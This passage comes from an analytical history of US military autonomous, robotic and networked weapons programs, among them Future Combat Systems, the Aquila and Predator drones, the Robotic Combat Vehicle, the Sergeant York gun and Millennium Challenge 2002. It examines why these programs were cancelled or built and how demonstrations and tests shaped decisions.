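The Army had no complete FCS brigade to test, so analysts began simulating one in 2003. The simulated brigade completed missions faster than existing forces, killed the enemy at longer range and survived as well or better. Based on these results, the command that represented the Army's users expected FCS to be at least as good as the forces it would replace.

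In 2007 the Army cut the program from 18 systems to 14 to save money. An official told GAO that losing four systems had not affected the brigade's likely ability to win its simulated battles. But the analysts had never directly compared the two versions, because they had changed their data and models in between. The four systems may have added little, or the simulation may have been too crude to show the effect of losing them. The Army had no field results to determine which was true.

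Simulation works well for a product that improves on an older one, because engineers can check the model against years of experience. The FCS network had no such predecessor. A mobile phone connects to a fixed tower, but in FCS each radio had to relay messages for the others while all of them moved. A brigade might need as many as 5,000 connected devices, and by 2009 the Army had tested 30, according to GAO.

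Results from 30 nodes say little about 5,000, because each node has less capacity for its own messages as the network grows. In 2000 the engineers Piyush Gupta and P. R. Kumar showed that in a large network of randomly placed radios, each radio's share shrinks roughly in proportion to

1 / √(n log n)

where n is the number of radios. By this rule, each of 5,000 nodes would have about one-twentieth of the capacity that each had in a network of 30. The Army planned to divide the brigade's network into smaller ones, which would change the figure, but it had not tested anything close to the full size.

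Congress required by law that the Pentagon's 2009 review of the program consider whether "actual demonstrations, rather than simulations" had shown that the concept worked. The Pentagon's own criteria for the review included early prototypes and several limited demonstrations, but not that question. The first large test of the network was due in 2012, two or three years after the main design reviews for the crewed vehicles and a year before production.

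### What a network failure would have meant for the crews

FCS crews would have had three layers of protection. The network would help them avoid being shot at, the active protection system would destroy most of what the enemy fired, and light armor would stop the rest. GAO asked what would happen if each layer performed 10% worse than planned, but gave no answer. Some invented numbers show how quickly small shortfalls compound. Suppose each layer works independently and stops 80% of the attacks that reach it.

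| Situation | Attacks that get through, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| All three layers work as planned | 8 |
| Each layer performs 10% worse and stops 72% | 22 |
| The network layer stops nothing, and the others work as planned | 40 |
| The network layer stops nothing, but heavier armor stops 95% | 10 |

If the network failed, a crew with heavier armor would be almost as safe as the original plan intended, but with light armor the danger would be five times as great. A real failure might be worse than this, because an enemy who jammed the network could expose many vehicles at once, probably at the start of an attack.

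The order of the tests made this risk harder to reduce. If the 2012 test had shown that the network was too slow, the vehicle designers would have had little chance to add armor or make other changes. In its 2008 audit, GAO warned of "devastating consequences in a force that trades armor for information". Congress asked for a more exact answer in the 2009 review, including how far the network could degrade before the crews became much less safe. As of March 2009, no one had field data that could answer that question.

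An active protection system that destroys a rocket a few meters from a vehicle can also hit nearby soldiers or civilians with fragments. The Army knew about this danger and expected to continue testing the system for some time.

No crew ever fought in an FCS vehicle, so these risks remained theoretical. The best evidence came from Iraq and Afghanistan, where insurgents buried bombs and left before the Americans arrived. A network that finds enemy vehicles quickly is little help to a crew about to drive over a bomb. RAND concluded that no level of tactical intelligence then achievable could replace physical protection in these wars. The Army had expected a force designed for major battles to do well in other kinds of war, and was slow to revise that view.

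One of the three layers, active protection, has since proved effective. Israeli tanks have used a system called Trophy in combat since 2011, and the US Army later bought it for the Abrams. Both armies added it to heavily armored tanks, whereas FCS would have relied on active protection to make up for light armor.

### Requirements, management or money?

Secretary of Defense Robert Gates ended the vehicle program in April 2009. He said the vehicles, which were supposed to make up for thinner armor with better information, did not adequately reflect the lessons of Iraq and Afghanistan. He also criticized the contract because its fees gave the government little leverage over costs.

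RAND likewise found fault with both the requirements and the way the Army ran the program. It traced several failures to management:

- The Army tried to invent technologies, design vehicles and prepare for production at the same time, and it had too few technical experts of its own to check Boeing's work.
- FCS depended on two separate radio programs. For several years their managers barred engineers from talking to FCS engineers, because they did not want reports of technical trouble to spread.
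- The government controlled so much of the design that Boeing could always blame it for poor performance, which made it hard to withhold any of the company's fee.

Money was also a factor. Early budget cuts disrupted the schedule, and the Army restructured the program twice. By 2006 the estimated cost had risen 76% to $160.7 billion. In 2007, while the Army was paying for two wars, GAO reported independent estimates of $203 billion to $234 billion.

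Better management would probably have exposed the problems sooner and more cheaply. If the radio engineers had been free to talk, the vehicle designers might have learned years earlier how little data the network could carry. But better management would not have made the radios faster or the target recognition more reliable. The clearest failure in the requirements came before 2003, when the Army made crew protection depend on a network that nobody had built. That decision would have been dangerous even with unlimited money.

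RAND was more sympathetic to the vision itself. It judged the Army's intent "largely correct" and praised the decision to plan a whole brigade's equipment together instead of buying vehicles separately and connecting them afterward. The Army paid for the study, but the study's criticism is detailed enough that the praise seems sincere. Planning a brigade as a whole also does not require assuming that information can replace armor.

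### The Autonomous Navigation System

One part of FCS, the Autonomous Navigation System, continued for two years after the vehicles were cancelled. It was a package of sensors, computers and software meant to let a vehicle partly drive itself across rough terrain. The vehicle could follow a road, another vehicle or a soldier on foot, or a person could steer it remotely. The Army originally wanted the system for as many as 13 types of vehicle, crewed and uncrewed. After 2009 it planned to put the system on a new robot whose tasks would include dealing with roadside bombs.

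The National Research Council's 2002 assessment of Army ground robots described four imaginary robots in order of increasing autonomy. The first was a remote-controlled machine for searching tunnels and buildings, the second was a "donkey" that followed soldiers and carried their supplies, and the fourth was a team of vehicles that hunted the enemy by itself. The assessment also warned that most experiments in unknown terrain were still to come.

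The Navigation System improved somewhat on the robots of 2002. GAO's *Cancellation of the Army's Autonomous Navigation System* (2012) records that its contractor, General Dynamics Robotic Systems, had finished about 90% of the hardware and 75% of the software. The contractor had tested the system on nine vehicles, which avoided obstacles and followed a leader or a route over varied ground. None was an FCS vehicle, because the contractor never had one to use.

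The unfinished software covered some of the most advanced functions, including driving at higher speeds and following a soldier safely. The vehicles had driven at moderate speeds but not at the speeds the Army required. Following a soldier was the task of the council's second robot, near the easy end of its list, but a mistake could kill the soldier.

Higher speeds are difficult partly because of geometry. A faster vehicle has to detect hazards farther away, and ditches quickly become hard to see. If a sensor is H meters above flat ground and a ditch w meters wide begins R meters ahead, the ditch takes up an angle of roughly

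H × w / (R × (R + w)) radians

The stopping distances calculated earlier for the Autonomous Land Vehicle are 20 m at 36 km/h and 44 m at 60 km/h. Seen from a height of 2 m, a ditch 1 m wide covers about 0.27° at 20 m but only 0.06° at 44 m. A rock's apparent size falls by about half over the same range, while the ditch's falls by almost four-fifths. A vehicle that reliably avoids rocks at moderate speed may therefore still drive into a ditch at a higher speed.

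The Army cancelled the system in 2011, before any independent operational test. The demonstrations were encouraging, but most of the evidence came from the developer and the Army, and the council's question about how the system would perform in unfamiliar terrain was still largely unanswered.

Before the cancellation, the Army asked a "Red Team" of robotics experts to compare the system with six others, including two Marine Corps robots and Google's driverless car. The team had ten days, ran no field trials and did not use test reports, though its members had seen many of the earlier demonstrations. They found that the system's basic navigation was not unique and that there was no case for further investment without a military requirement. They also noted that the Army's system could drive off-road, while the commercial systems had operated almost entirely on paved roads.

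The cost comparison was hard to interpret. The Navigation System would have cost about $250,000 per vehicle, compared with more than $300,000 for each Marine robot and $150,000 for Google's. Part of the Navigation System's price came from old FCS requirements, such as driving backward as fast as forward, using sensors that an enemy could not easily detect, and surviving shock and electromagnetic interference. The Army had told the contractor to keep designing to these requirements even after it cancelled FCS, but the Red Team did not credit the system for meeting them in any of its five measures.

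GAO concluded that the Army had made considerable progress, that the system was incomplete, and that the Pentagon had no approved requirement for a robot with these abilities. It did not say whether the Army was right to stop. The Army had set requirements in 2003 for machines that nobody knew how to build. By 2011 much of the navigation system worked, but the Army had failed to get a requirement approved for the robot that would carry it, partly because its users' priorities kept changing. Commanders in the field had asked for robots to deal with bombs, but officials ranked other needs higher, in part because the bomb-detecting sensors were not ready either. The cancellation freed about $2.5 billion in planned spending for fiscal 2013 to 2017. The military continued to fund research on several other ground robots, most of them much less developed than the cancelled system.

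## Why were some autonomous systems cancelled while others were built?

The Army gave Future Combat Systems requirements that nobody knew how to meet, and the Pentagon later cancelled the program. Other programs also began with ambitious ideas, and some produced machines that troops used for decades, so this one failure does not show that ambitious requirements usually lead to cancellation.

### Aquila and the Predator

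Pentagon officials in the 1970s believed that drones could take over dangerous and politically sensitive flights for less money than crewed aircraft, according to GAO's *Status of the Remotely Piloted Aircraft Programs* (1977). One of their projects was Aquila, a small propeller-driven drone for the Army. In *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (1997), GAO official Louis Rodrigues told Congress that Aquila was originally meant to be carried by four soldiers and to do a fairly simple job, showing commanders enemy forces that ground observers could not see.

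The Army came to expect much more of Aquila, which had to find targets by day and night, aim a laser at them for guided artillery shells, correct the fire of ordinary guns and survive Soviet air defenses. To survive, it needed a jam-resistant radio link, but that link degraded the video and made targets harder to find. All the equipment had to fit in an aircraft that weighed about 265 pounds (120 kg). Rodrigues called this "requirements creep". Some of it happened early, since GAO's *Army's Remotely Piloted Vehicle Shows Good Potential* (1982) already listed laser targeting among the drone's purposes.

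In 1978 the Army expected to spend $563 million on 780 aircraft. By 1987 it expected to spend about $2 billion on 376, raising the program cost per aircraft from $0.7 million to $5.4 million, including inflation.

Soldiers flew Aquila 105 times at Fort Hood, Texas, in the main phase of its operational test in early 1987. It completed all its required tasks on only seven of those flights, according to GAO's *Aquila Remotely Piloted Vehicle* (1987).

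| Task | Army's minimum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Launch within 60 minutes | 80% | 34% |
| Complete the flight and return | 70% | 84% |
| Find a moving group of vehicles | 50% | 23% |
| Find a stationary group of vehicles | 30% | 12% |
| Direct ordinary artillery onto a stationary target | 85% | 39% |

Even a drone that met every minimum would have failed most of its missions. If the tasks are independent, the chance of launching on time, flying successfully, finding a moving group and directing artillery onto it is

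0.80 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.85 ≈ 0.24

The chance is only 14% for a stationary group. GAO found that nobody had analyzed whether a drone that met these criteria would be useful in combat.

The conditions also favored Aquila. The soldiers flew the drone in daylight and good weather, over ground that was less rugged and had thinner vegetation than central Europe, where the Army planned to use it. A simulated air defense weapon locked onto the drone, but the Army left the likely effect of such weapons out of the mission scores. Operators found 22% of uncovered vehicles but only 10% of those under camouflage nets.

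The Pentagon called some of GAO's criticism too harsh and blamed the poor results largely on the soldiers' inexperience. Test officials agreed that better search methods would have helped, and the task was compared to searching the countryside through a soda straw. But training could not fix a faulty launcher, and Congress soon withdrew its support.

The Predator began as a demonstration, which let the military try the aircraft before committing to a full program. Its designers adapted an existing drone, the Gnat 750, and wanted the new aircraft to fly 500 nautical miles (926 km), stay over an area for more than 20 hours and send back pictures almost immediately. In 1995, during the demonstration, the military sent Predators to Albania for flights over Bosnia. It lost two, one to enemy fire and the other apparently to engine failure. Engineers then added a sensor for bad weather, and the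 drones returned to the region in 1996.

The Predator also did badly in its operational test. In 2001 the Pentagon's independent test office judged it neither effective nor suitable for combat as tested, partly because even rain could disrupt its missions. By then the Air Force had been using it for years. The Predator had gained new requirements too, including a laser designator in 1999 and missiles in 2001. But engineers added these to an aircraft that already worked, whereas Aquila needed its laser from the start.

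The Predator and Aquila had very different jobs, so comparing them doesn't show that demonstrations are better than written requirements. The Predator was several times heavier, could use satellite navigation and flew where air defenses were fairly weak. It would have failed Aquila's requirements as well, since four soldiers could not have carried it and Soviet missiles could easily have shot it down.

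### The carrier drone that became a tanker

The Navy's carrier drone began as a strike aircraft. In 2003 the Pentagon combined Air Force and Navy projects into J-UCAS, the joint combat drone in its 2005 roadmap. Planners imagined it attacking air defenses deep in hostile territory. After the joint program ended in 2006, the Air Force turned to a new bomber, while the Navy paid Northrop Grumman to show that a tailless drone could operate from a carrier.

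In July 2013 the company's X-47B landed twice on the carrier *George H. W. Bush*. On its next approach, the aircraft detected a fault in a navigation computer and diverted to an airfield on shore, as designed. In 2015 it refueled in flight. These were difficult tasks, but the X-47B never had to find or attack a target.

The Navy then planned a drone for surveillance and light strike missions. Some members of Congress wanted a stealthy aircraft that could bomb well-defended targets, and the disagreement delayed the competition for years. In 2016 the Pentagon turned the project into a tanker, later named the MQ-25. Navy fighters were spending a fifth or more of their flights refueling other fighters at the time, so a tanker would be useful immediately. Boeing won the contract in 2018, and its test aircraft refueled a Navy fighter in June 2021. The Navy had hoped to put the tanker in service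 by 2024 but postponed this by at least two years.

The X-47B had done nearly everything the Navy asked of it, so test results cannot explain this change. Critics suspected that naval aviators were protecting their crewed fighters. The Navy's defenders answered that carrier crews would learn to work with drones by using a tanker before anyone relied on a drone in battle. Both explanations may be right. The change also removed the hardest safety problem, telling targets from bystanders, before the Navy had tested a carrier drone on it.

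### The Remote Minehunting System

The Navy wanted to find mines without sending a crewed ship among them. Its Remote Minehunting System used a diesel-powered craft, about 7 m long, that towed a sonar. The craft traveled mostly underwater and drew air through a mast. The Navy first intended the system for destroyers and later for the Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship with interchangeable sets of equipment.

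The requirement was an average of 75 hours between failures serious enough to stop a mission. In tests up to 2015 the system averaged less than 25 hours. If failures occur at random, the chance of completing a mission of t hours with an average of m hours between failures is

R = e^(−t/m)

The craft has a 73% chance of completing a 24-hour mission without a failure at the required reliability, but only a 38% chance if it averages 25 hours between failures. The Navy stopped buying it in 2016, after years of repairs and an independent review.

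Congressional testimony published by the Hudson Institute, a think tank, blames requirements for the ship's equipment that "outstripped the technology of the time". This explanation fits the minehunting craft less well than Aquila, since running a diesel engine and a towing winch for 75 hours requires no new science. The testimony also cites repeated changes to how the Navy planned to use the equipment and a lack of direction from its leaders. The Navy kept the idea after cancelling the craft, and in 2023 it finally declared a set of mine-clearing equipment ready for initial use, with an uncrewed surface boat to tow the sonar.

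### What happened to the Robotic Combat Vehicle?

In January 2018 General Mark Milley, then the Army's chief of staff, described a future army that would depend on technologies "that do not yet exist", in the words of *Army Chief Wants Robotic Vehicles, AI for Future Battles* (2018). A year later the Army planned three Robotic Combat Vehicles (RCVs), according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025). The light one would weigh up to 10 tons, and the Army would accept its loss in battle. The heavy one would weigh up to 30 tons, defeat any known armored vehicle and survive as well as a crewed one. Operators in other vehicles would control the robots as they scouted ahead of a formation and guarded its flanks.

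The Army applied a lesson from Future Combat Systems to the Robotic Combat Vehicle. It planned to build prototypes first and let soldiers use them to develop the concept of operations and the requirements, according to a U.S. Army budget document. In 2023 it postponed the medium version and paid four companies about $25 million for two light prototypes each (John, *Army selects four companies for Robotic Combat Vehicle prototypes*, 2023). By March 2024 it had replaced the three versions with a single chassis.

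The driving software was still not ready. After an assessment in June 2024, an official said industry was "nowhere near where people think" in off-road autonomy. The Army's own software package also had problems, and even optimistic officials expected soldiers to use the first robots only for limited missions.

In March 2025 companies heard that Textron had won the Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) competition. On May 1 a general told staff by email that "RCV will stop development", according to Breaking Defense's *Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition*. Army leaders had picked the program for cuts during a budget review, and one official objected to paying a single company almost $3 million per vehicle. Senator Susan Collins called the decision "a real mistake", as Defense Daily reported in *Collins Slams Army's Decision To Cancel Robotic Combat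 Vehicle*. In July a Senate committee still wanted the Army to buy six of the vehicles for $19 million, according to Minadeo's *Senate authorizers still want the Army to buy six RCVs next year* (2025).

The Congressional Research Service thought the Army was changing direction but had not given up on the Robotic Combat Vehicle. In August 2025 the Army asked companies for a robot costing less than $650,000, according to Breaking Defense's *Army moving out with cheaper Robotic Combat Vehicle competition* (2025). The Army wanted remote control and software for following a leader or a set route. By December it had dropped its own driving software and planned to seek different companies for different missions, according to Breaking Defense's *Possible cuts loom as Army streamlines ground vehicle autonomy efforts* (2025).

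In July 2026 the Army selected four companies to develop robots that clear minefields and other obstacles. Breaking Defense's *Army selects four companies for new autonomous breaching program* (2026) mentions a "reboot" of the RCV program and lists the Army's priorities as breaching, supply and firing weapons at a distance. A month later the Army chose six companies to build robots that carry supplies to the front and wounded soldiers back, according to Breaking Defense's *Army awards 6 companies prototype contracts for last tactical mile program*. Army units will try both kinds of robot in early 2027. In November 2026 Shephard's *A medium UGV market emerges as the US weighs up its options* still called the RCV "cancelled", which is accurate for the 2025 program, although parts of the idea survive in these narrower projects. The armed robotic scout that Army planners imagined in 2019 has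 no clear successor so far.

### Why cancelled programs are a biased sample

Much of what outsiders know about these programs comes from audits, which tend to focus on failing programs. GAO published at least five reports that covered Aquila between 1977 and 1987. When a program succeeds, people have less reason to compare the finished machine with what was promised early on. Few people who remember the Predator's missions also remember that it did poorly in its operational test.

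Uneven records can make extravagant requirements look riskier than they are. Suppose the Pentagon starts 40 programs, 20 with extravagant requirements and 20 with modest ones, and cancels half of each group. Auditors document the extravagance in all 10 of the extravagant programs that were cancelled, but it appears in the surviving records of only two of the 10 that were not. A historian would count 12 extravagant programs, of which the Pentagon cancelled 10, or 83%. The other 28 would look modest, and the Pentagon cancelled 10 of those, or 36%. The historian would conclude that extravagance more than doubles the risk of cancellation, although the true rate is 50% in both groups.

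Supporters of ambitious programs can make the opposite mistake of considering only the successes. When a reporter asked Milley how the Army would avoid another Future Combat Systems, he pointed to the successful "Big Five" weapons of the 1980s, including the Abrams tank, according to Breaking Defense (2018). His examples show that the Army can make large technical advances, but he chose them because they worked. They did not include the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which the Pentagon cancelled in 1985.

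Secret programs are missing from public lists of both cancelled and built systems. The Air Force acknowledged the RQ-170, a stealthy reconnaissance drone, only in 2009, after photographers had spotted it in Afghanistan. Anyone counting public programs in 2008 would have missed it. Some of the strike drones that seem to have disappeared after 2006 may also have continued in secret, and secret programs that failed may never become public.

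A partial remedy is to choose programs by when they began and follow them all, whatever their outcome. Rodrigues's testimony comes close to doing this, because it covers eight drone programs from 1979 onward. The table lists the six other than Aquila and the Predator, with their later histories.

| Program | Intended job | Early problems | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pioneer | Spot targets for battleship guns | Crashes during recovery on ships and from radio interference | Flew in the 1991 Gulf War, Somalia and Bosnia |
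| Medium Range | Film targets ahead of air strikes | The Air Force's cameras did not fit the Navy's aircraft | Cancelled in 1993 |
| Hunter | Watch enemy forces up to 200 km away | Only 4 of 11 relay flights succeeded; several crashes | Program ended in 1996; flew in Kosovo and Iraq |
| Outrider | Scout for brigades | Expected range grew from 50 to 200 km | Dropped in 1999 |
| Global Hawk | Watch large areas from up to 65,000 feet | Late first flight, then large cost overruns | In use from 2001 |
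| DarkStar | Film heavily defended areas without detection | Crashed on its second flight | Cancelled in 1999 |

### Requirements, cost, rivalry and war

Excessive requirements explain some of these cancellations well. Aquila was too small for the equipment it had to carry, and Outrider had to meet Hunter's range requirement as well as its own. But Global Hawk was at least as ambitious as either, and it entered service. Its designers could make it large because soldiers did not have to carry it to the front.

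Officials often cite cost when they cancel a system, as they did for the RCV and the Medium Range drone. But an impossible requirement makes a program expensive, so the requirement may be the underlying problem. Global Hawk's cost rose enough to trigger legal reviews in 2005 and 2011, yet the Air Force kept flying it. Cost seems to matter most when commanders can do without the machine or expect to find a cheaper one.

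Rivalry among the services and their reluctance to adopt drones had some effect on which systems were built. GAO's *DOD's Use of Remotely Piloted Vehicle Technology Offers Opportunities for Saving Lives* (1981) reported that experts thought engineers could overcome the technical limits of drones if the services took a real interest. Cooperation also caused problems when the Navy built an aircraft too small for the Air Force's cameras. But most of the evidence of reluctance comes from the early years, and by 1996 the Air Force was willing to take over the Predator.

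A change in the threat may have contributed to the RCV's cancellation. The war in Ukraine had shown that cheap drones could destroy expensive vehicles, and General Randy George, the Army's chief of staff, said in March 2025 that recent changes in technology would probably change what the Army bought. By contrast, when the Army abandoned the Aquila drone, it still faced the threat Aquila was meant to counter, Soviet forces in Europe.

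Whether a war was under way seems to explain more than any of these factors. Pioneer, Hunter, Predator and Global Hawk all had serious early problems, but each was available when commanders urgently needed pictures from the air. Even a mediocre drone was better than none for them, and its operators could report which faults mattered most. There was no such war while Aquila was being developed. This reasoning is partly circular, because a program must have survived, or at least delivered some aircraft, to be available when a war begins. With only eight programs, the pattern could also be due to chance.

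If the pattern is real, a vision of what a system could do can get a program started, but a narrower and more urgent job often determines what troops receive. The military first used the Predator in war for surveillance, and the carrier drone became a refueling tanker. Narrowing the job usually makes testing easier too, but that advantage can disappear if the military later adds weapons or uses the system in a different kind of war.

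### Did any program end for safety reasons?

Officials did not publicly give danger to people as the main reason for ending any of these programs. Hunter came closest to being an exception, because several crashes in a short time grounded it for months before the Pentagon let its contract expire. But Rodrigues attributed its problems to rushed integration and poor logistics planning, and the Army later flew it in two wars. The Predator's record suggests that accidents alone rarely end a drone program. By 2014 nearly half of the Air Force's Predators had been in a major accident, according to *The Washington Post*, and the service kept flying them. When no crew is aboard, a crash can seem to be mainly a loss of equipment, even though the aircraft may fall on someone.

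The minehunter's poor reliability was only partly a safety concern. If the craft breaks down, its operators know they have not finished the search. A sonar that misses a mine is more dangerous, because a ship may enter water that its crew believes is clear. The requirement for 75 hours between failures applied only to breakdowns, not to missed mines.

The assessment of the RCV's off-road driving bore directly on the safety of nearby soldiers, but the officials who explained the cancellation talked about price and competition. They may also have worried about accidents without saying so. Better evidence that safety concerns lead to cancellation would be a program that was affordable and met its performance requirements but still ended because it endangered its own troops or bystanders. None of the programs compared here fits that description.

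## How do visions shape demonstrations and exercises?

Officials often decide a program's future after watching a demonstration or reading the results of an exercise. A demonstration shows that a system can do something at least once, under conditions its organizers choose. A test is meant to find out whether the system works, so failure has to be a possible result. An event's official name doesn't reliably show which kind it is, and many events combine the two.

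Some invented numbers show why the difference matters. Suppose an official thinks a new weapon has an even chance of being good enough. In a hard trial, a good weapon passes 90% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time. If the weapon passes, the chance that it is good rises to

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.30) = 0.75

If the organizers make the trial so easy that a bad weapon also passes 90% of the time, the official learns nothing from a pass, and the chance that the weapon is good stays at 50%.

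An imagined capability can weaken a trial because organizers tend to take both the scenario and the measure of success from the same picture of future war that justified the program. People who have committed money or careers to that picture also decide what happens after a failure. This can happen without dishonesty. The staff of the Autonomous Land Vehicle, for instance, had sensible reasons to pick routes without small obstacles.

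### Counting trucks on the Ho Chi Minh trail

During the Vietnam War, North Vietnam trucked supplies south through the jungle of Laos. The supplies were concentrated in the North Vietnamese heartland, but the White House seldom let pilots attack them there, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ho Chi Minh Trail*. In 1966 the Jasons, a group of scientists who advised the Pentagon, proposed a barrier of mines and battery-powered sensors. They thought it could use "currently available or nearly available components", according to the magazine's *Igloo White*. They expected the North Vietnamese to adapt and planned to keep changing the barrier in response.

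Igloo White, the sensor network along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, began work in late 1967. Aircraft dropped the sensors, other aircraft relayed their signals, and a center in Thailand used the signals to identify targets for commanders to attack, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White*. Some sensors detected ground vibrations and others detected sound. If two sensors 500 m apart went off a minute apart, the center could infer that a truck was moving at 30 km/h and predict where it would be when an aircraft arrived.

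In October 1969 General William Westmoreland, the Army's chief of staff, predicted a battlefield on which "enemy forces will be located, tracked, and targeted almost instantaneously". He based this partly on experience with sensors in Vietnam. He still expected people to fight alongside machines, and also described "a continuing need for highly mobile forces" in the published text, *Gen. Westmoreland on the Army of the Future*.

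The Air Force measured its success on the Ho Chi Minh Trail largely by the number of trucks it destroyed or damaged. Gunship crews made many of the claims at night, using infrared and low-light cameras. For a time, they could count a truck as destroyed if a 40 mm shell hit it, even if it did not explode. For the dry season of 1970–71, the Air Force claimed more than 20,000 trucks destroyed or damaged, which exceeded some American estimates of all the trucks in North Vietnam. Daytime photographs showed far fewer wrecks, and airmen joked that a "Great Laotian Truck Eater" removed the rest overnight. Intelligence analysts in Washington discounted the claims heavily.

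Some of the gap has an innocent explanation. North Vietnam imported new trucks, and its crews towed away wrecks and repaired what they could, so the Air Force could count the same truck several times. If mechanics return a share r of the trucks that are hit, and gunships eventually hit every repaired truck again, N trucks produce

N / (1 − r)

claims. With r at 80%, 1,000 trucks produce 5,000 claims, and every crew has reported honestly. In 1971 the Air Force fired at parked trucks from a gunship to check its scoring. It found that a 40 mm hit often left a truck repairable, and it tightened its rules for the next season.

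The North Vietnamese also tried to deceive the Americans. According to accounts of the war, they played recordings of truck noise near microphones and hung containers of urine near chemical sensors meant to detect people. Drivers lit oily rags beside undamaged trucks so that pilots would think they had hit them. Writers often repeat the urine story without documenting it, and nobody knows how many attacks these tricks diverted. But the tricks could distort the count of trucks hit as well as the targeting, because a false convoy could attract an attack and pilots could then mistake a fire in the dark for a hit.

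The Air Force had other ways to check, including the photographs and road-watch teams on the ground that it had relied on before the sensors arrived, according to The Ho Chi Minh Trail, a website by a participant in the war. But it also used sensor data to estimate how many supplies got through, so a sensor error could affect both its list of targets and its estimate of the results.

In spring 1972 North Vietnam attacked the South with tanks and heavy guns, some of which had come down the Ho Chi Minh Trail. The attack showed that a great deal had got past the bombing, though more might have arrived without it. The sensors were useful in an easier setting at Khe Sanh in 1968, where American marines used them to aim artillery at troops approaching their base and valued the warning.

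The truck counts show little sign of deliberate staging. Crews had to judge damage from the air, at night, often under fire. But commanders compared results by the number of trucks, which gave people a reason to count generously and little reason to look for missing wrecks.

### What the Sergeant York could do

The Sergeant York was supposed to protect American tanks from helicopters and low-flying aircraft. It had two 40 mm guns on a tank chassis, a radar that searched for aircraft, and a computer that classified them, chose a target and aimed the guns. The Army required contractors to build it from parts that already worked, and the winner, Ford Aerospace, adapted the F-16 fighter's radar.

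A radar of this kind separates aircraft from the ground by the change in frequency of the echo, which is

Δf = 2v / λ

where v is the speed toward the radar and λ is the wavelength. At a wavelength of 3 cm, an aircraft approaching at 200 m/s shifts the echo by about 13,000 Hz, while a hillside does not shift it at all. The body of a hovering helicopter does not shift it either, so the software has to look for the moving blades. In 1985 Stars and Stripes (1985) reported that the software could not separate hovering helicopters from echoes off the ground. The radar also had trouble following slow helicopters at low altitude, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Gun designed to protect ground troops* (1985).

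The Army learned about problems with the Sergeant York gun late because it had scheduled little testing before production. GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986) records that the Army postponed trials in cold climates, under electromagnetic interference and as part of a larger force. Connor (1984), a GAO official, described to the Senate a five-day trial in 1984 in which the contractor maintained the guns. Three guns hit moving targets and tracked several aircraft at once, even with some jamming, but they had trouble keeping up with M60 tanks.

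Two larger tests in 1985 had almost opposite results. In a developmental test, the gun met 141 of 163 contract specifications. One of the important failures endangered the crew, because no sound warned a driver whose head was exposed that the turret was about to turn. In the operational test that followed, the Pentagon's new independent test office found the gun ineffective, and Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger cancelled it that August.

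Ford said it had met the specifications, the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported. The gun came fairly close to meeting them. Ford's warranty covered only those specifications, and even Congress had tied further money to them, requiring Weinberger to certify that the gun "meets or exceeds the performance specifications of its contract", according to Time.

The decisive assumption in the operational test was that Soviet pilots could attack from up to 6 km away. The pilots who played the Soviet side were allowed to hover that far from their targets, but the gun could only hit targets about 4 km away, and no improvement to the radar would have helped beyond that range. James Ambrose, the Army's under secretary, objected that this threat was largely theoretical because Soviet pilots could not hit anything from 6 km in a real battle, especially among the hills and clouds of Europe. Pentagon officials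 thought they could. Ambrose may have been right about the weather, but an army that buys a gun to use for decades also has to consider that enemy missiles may improve.

The measure of success was just as contested. The Army would call the gun effective if friendly forces lost 27% to 36% less to air attack than they did with the older Vulcan gun. The Army ran 51 valid half-hour trials, which evaluators at one Army center thought were too few for such varied conditions. They gave more weight to about 1,200 individual chances to engage an aircraft, and judged the gun ineffective. A second Army agency left out trials in which it thought the aircraft had posed no threat, and concluded that the gun had met the criterion, while the Army's official evaluation was even more favorable.

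Each method had some justification. A gun cannot reduce losses to an aircraft that threatens nobody, so leaving out those trials can be fair, provided the rule exists before anyone sees the results. The larger sample was also less impressive than it looked, because engagements in the same trial share a crew, terrain and weather. If m engagements come from each trial and their results have a correlation of ρ, then n engagements are worth only

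n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 30 engagements per trial and a correlation of 0.1, which are invented values, 1,200 engagements are worth about 300.

Reliability did not depend on any of these choices. The Army wanted the gun to be available 90% of the time, but the gun was available at most 64% of the time. The Army's test agency estimated 33% when it included time spent waiting for parts and paperwork.

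### Latrine fans and reviewing stands

The best-known story about the Sergeant York is that it mistook a latrine's exhaust fan for a helicopter. The Los Angeles Times' *Shooting Down a Loser*, an editorial published just after the cancellation, attributes this to congressional investigators. The story is technically plausible because a fan, like a helicopter, has spinning blades. But neither Connor's testimony nor GAO's account of the tests mentions it, and the editorial's suggestion that the gun blew up the fan was only a guess.

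In another story, the gun turned toward a stand full of officials at a demonstration, and several were hurt as they scrambled to get away. We Are The Mighty, a popular military website, repeats the story, and a version had appeared in *The Atlantic* by 1982. No official record of the incident has been found. But it is well established that the gun malfunctioned repeatedly in front of reporters and congressional visitors, so if the Army staged these events, the staging did not hide the gun's faults.

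The most serious charge came from Representative Denny Smith, who accused the Army of faking tests, including some in which target drones carried radar reflectors, according to Defense Media Network. Testers normally add reflectors to make a small drone's weak echo more like that of a full-sized aircraft. But reflectors can also make a test too easy. A radar's detection range grows with the fourth root of the echo's strength, so a reflector that makes the echo 16 times too strong doubles the range. To show that the Army cheated, someone would have to compare the drone's echo with that of the aircraft it represented.

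### Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge 2002 was a war game set in 2007, with about 13,500 participants, some in real ships and aircraft and others in linked simulations. According to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, the game was meant to assess whether a joint force could carry out "rapid decisive operations". The idea was that American forces with better information could defeat a regional enemy quickly.

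The command had tried out related ideas in a game the year before. The controllers told Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general who played the enemy, that the Americans had destroyed all 21 of his buried ballistic missiles. The American side had never known where the missiles were, but the controllers assumed that future sensors would find them. Zenko (2015) writes in *Millennium Challenge* that the command then told Congress the game had supported its concepts.

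Van Riper returned to lead the enemy ("Red") side in 2002. The opposing "Blue" side had an airborne laser and two destroyers of a type nobody had built. It also fired 117 ship-launched interceptors against missiles. Van Riper (2002) writes in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* that this was 67 more than the Navy would have owned even if the first batch had arrived a year early. He warned against drawing any conclusions from Blue's success in missile defense.

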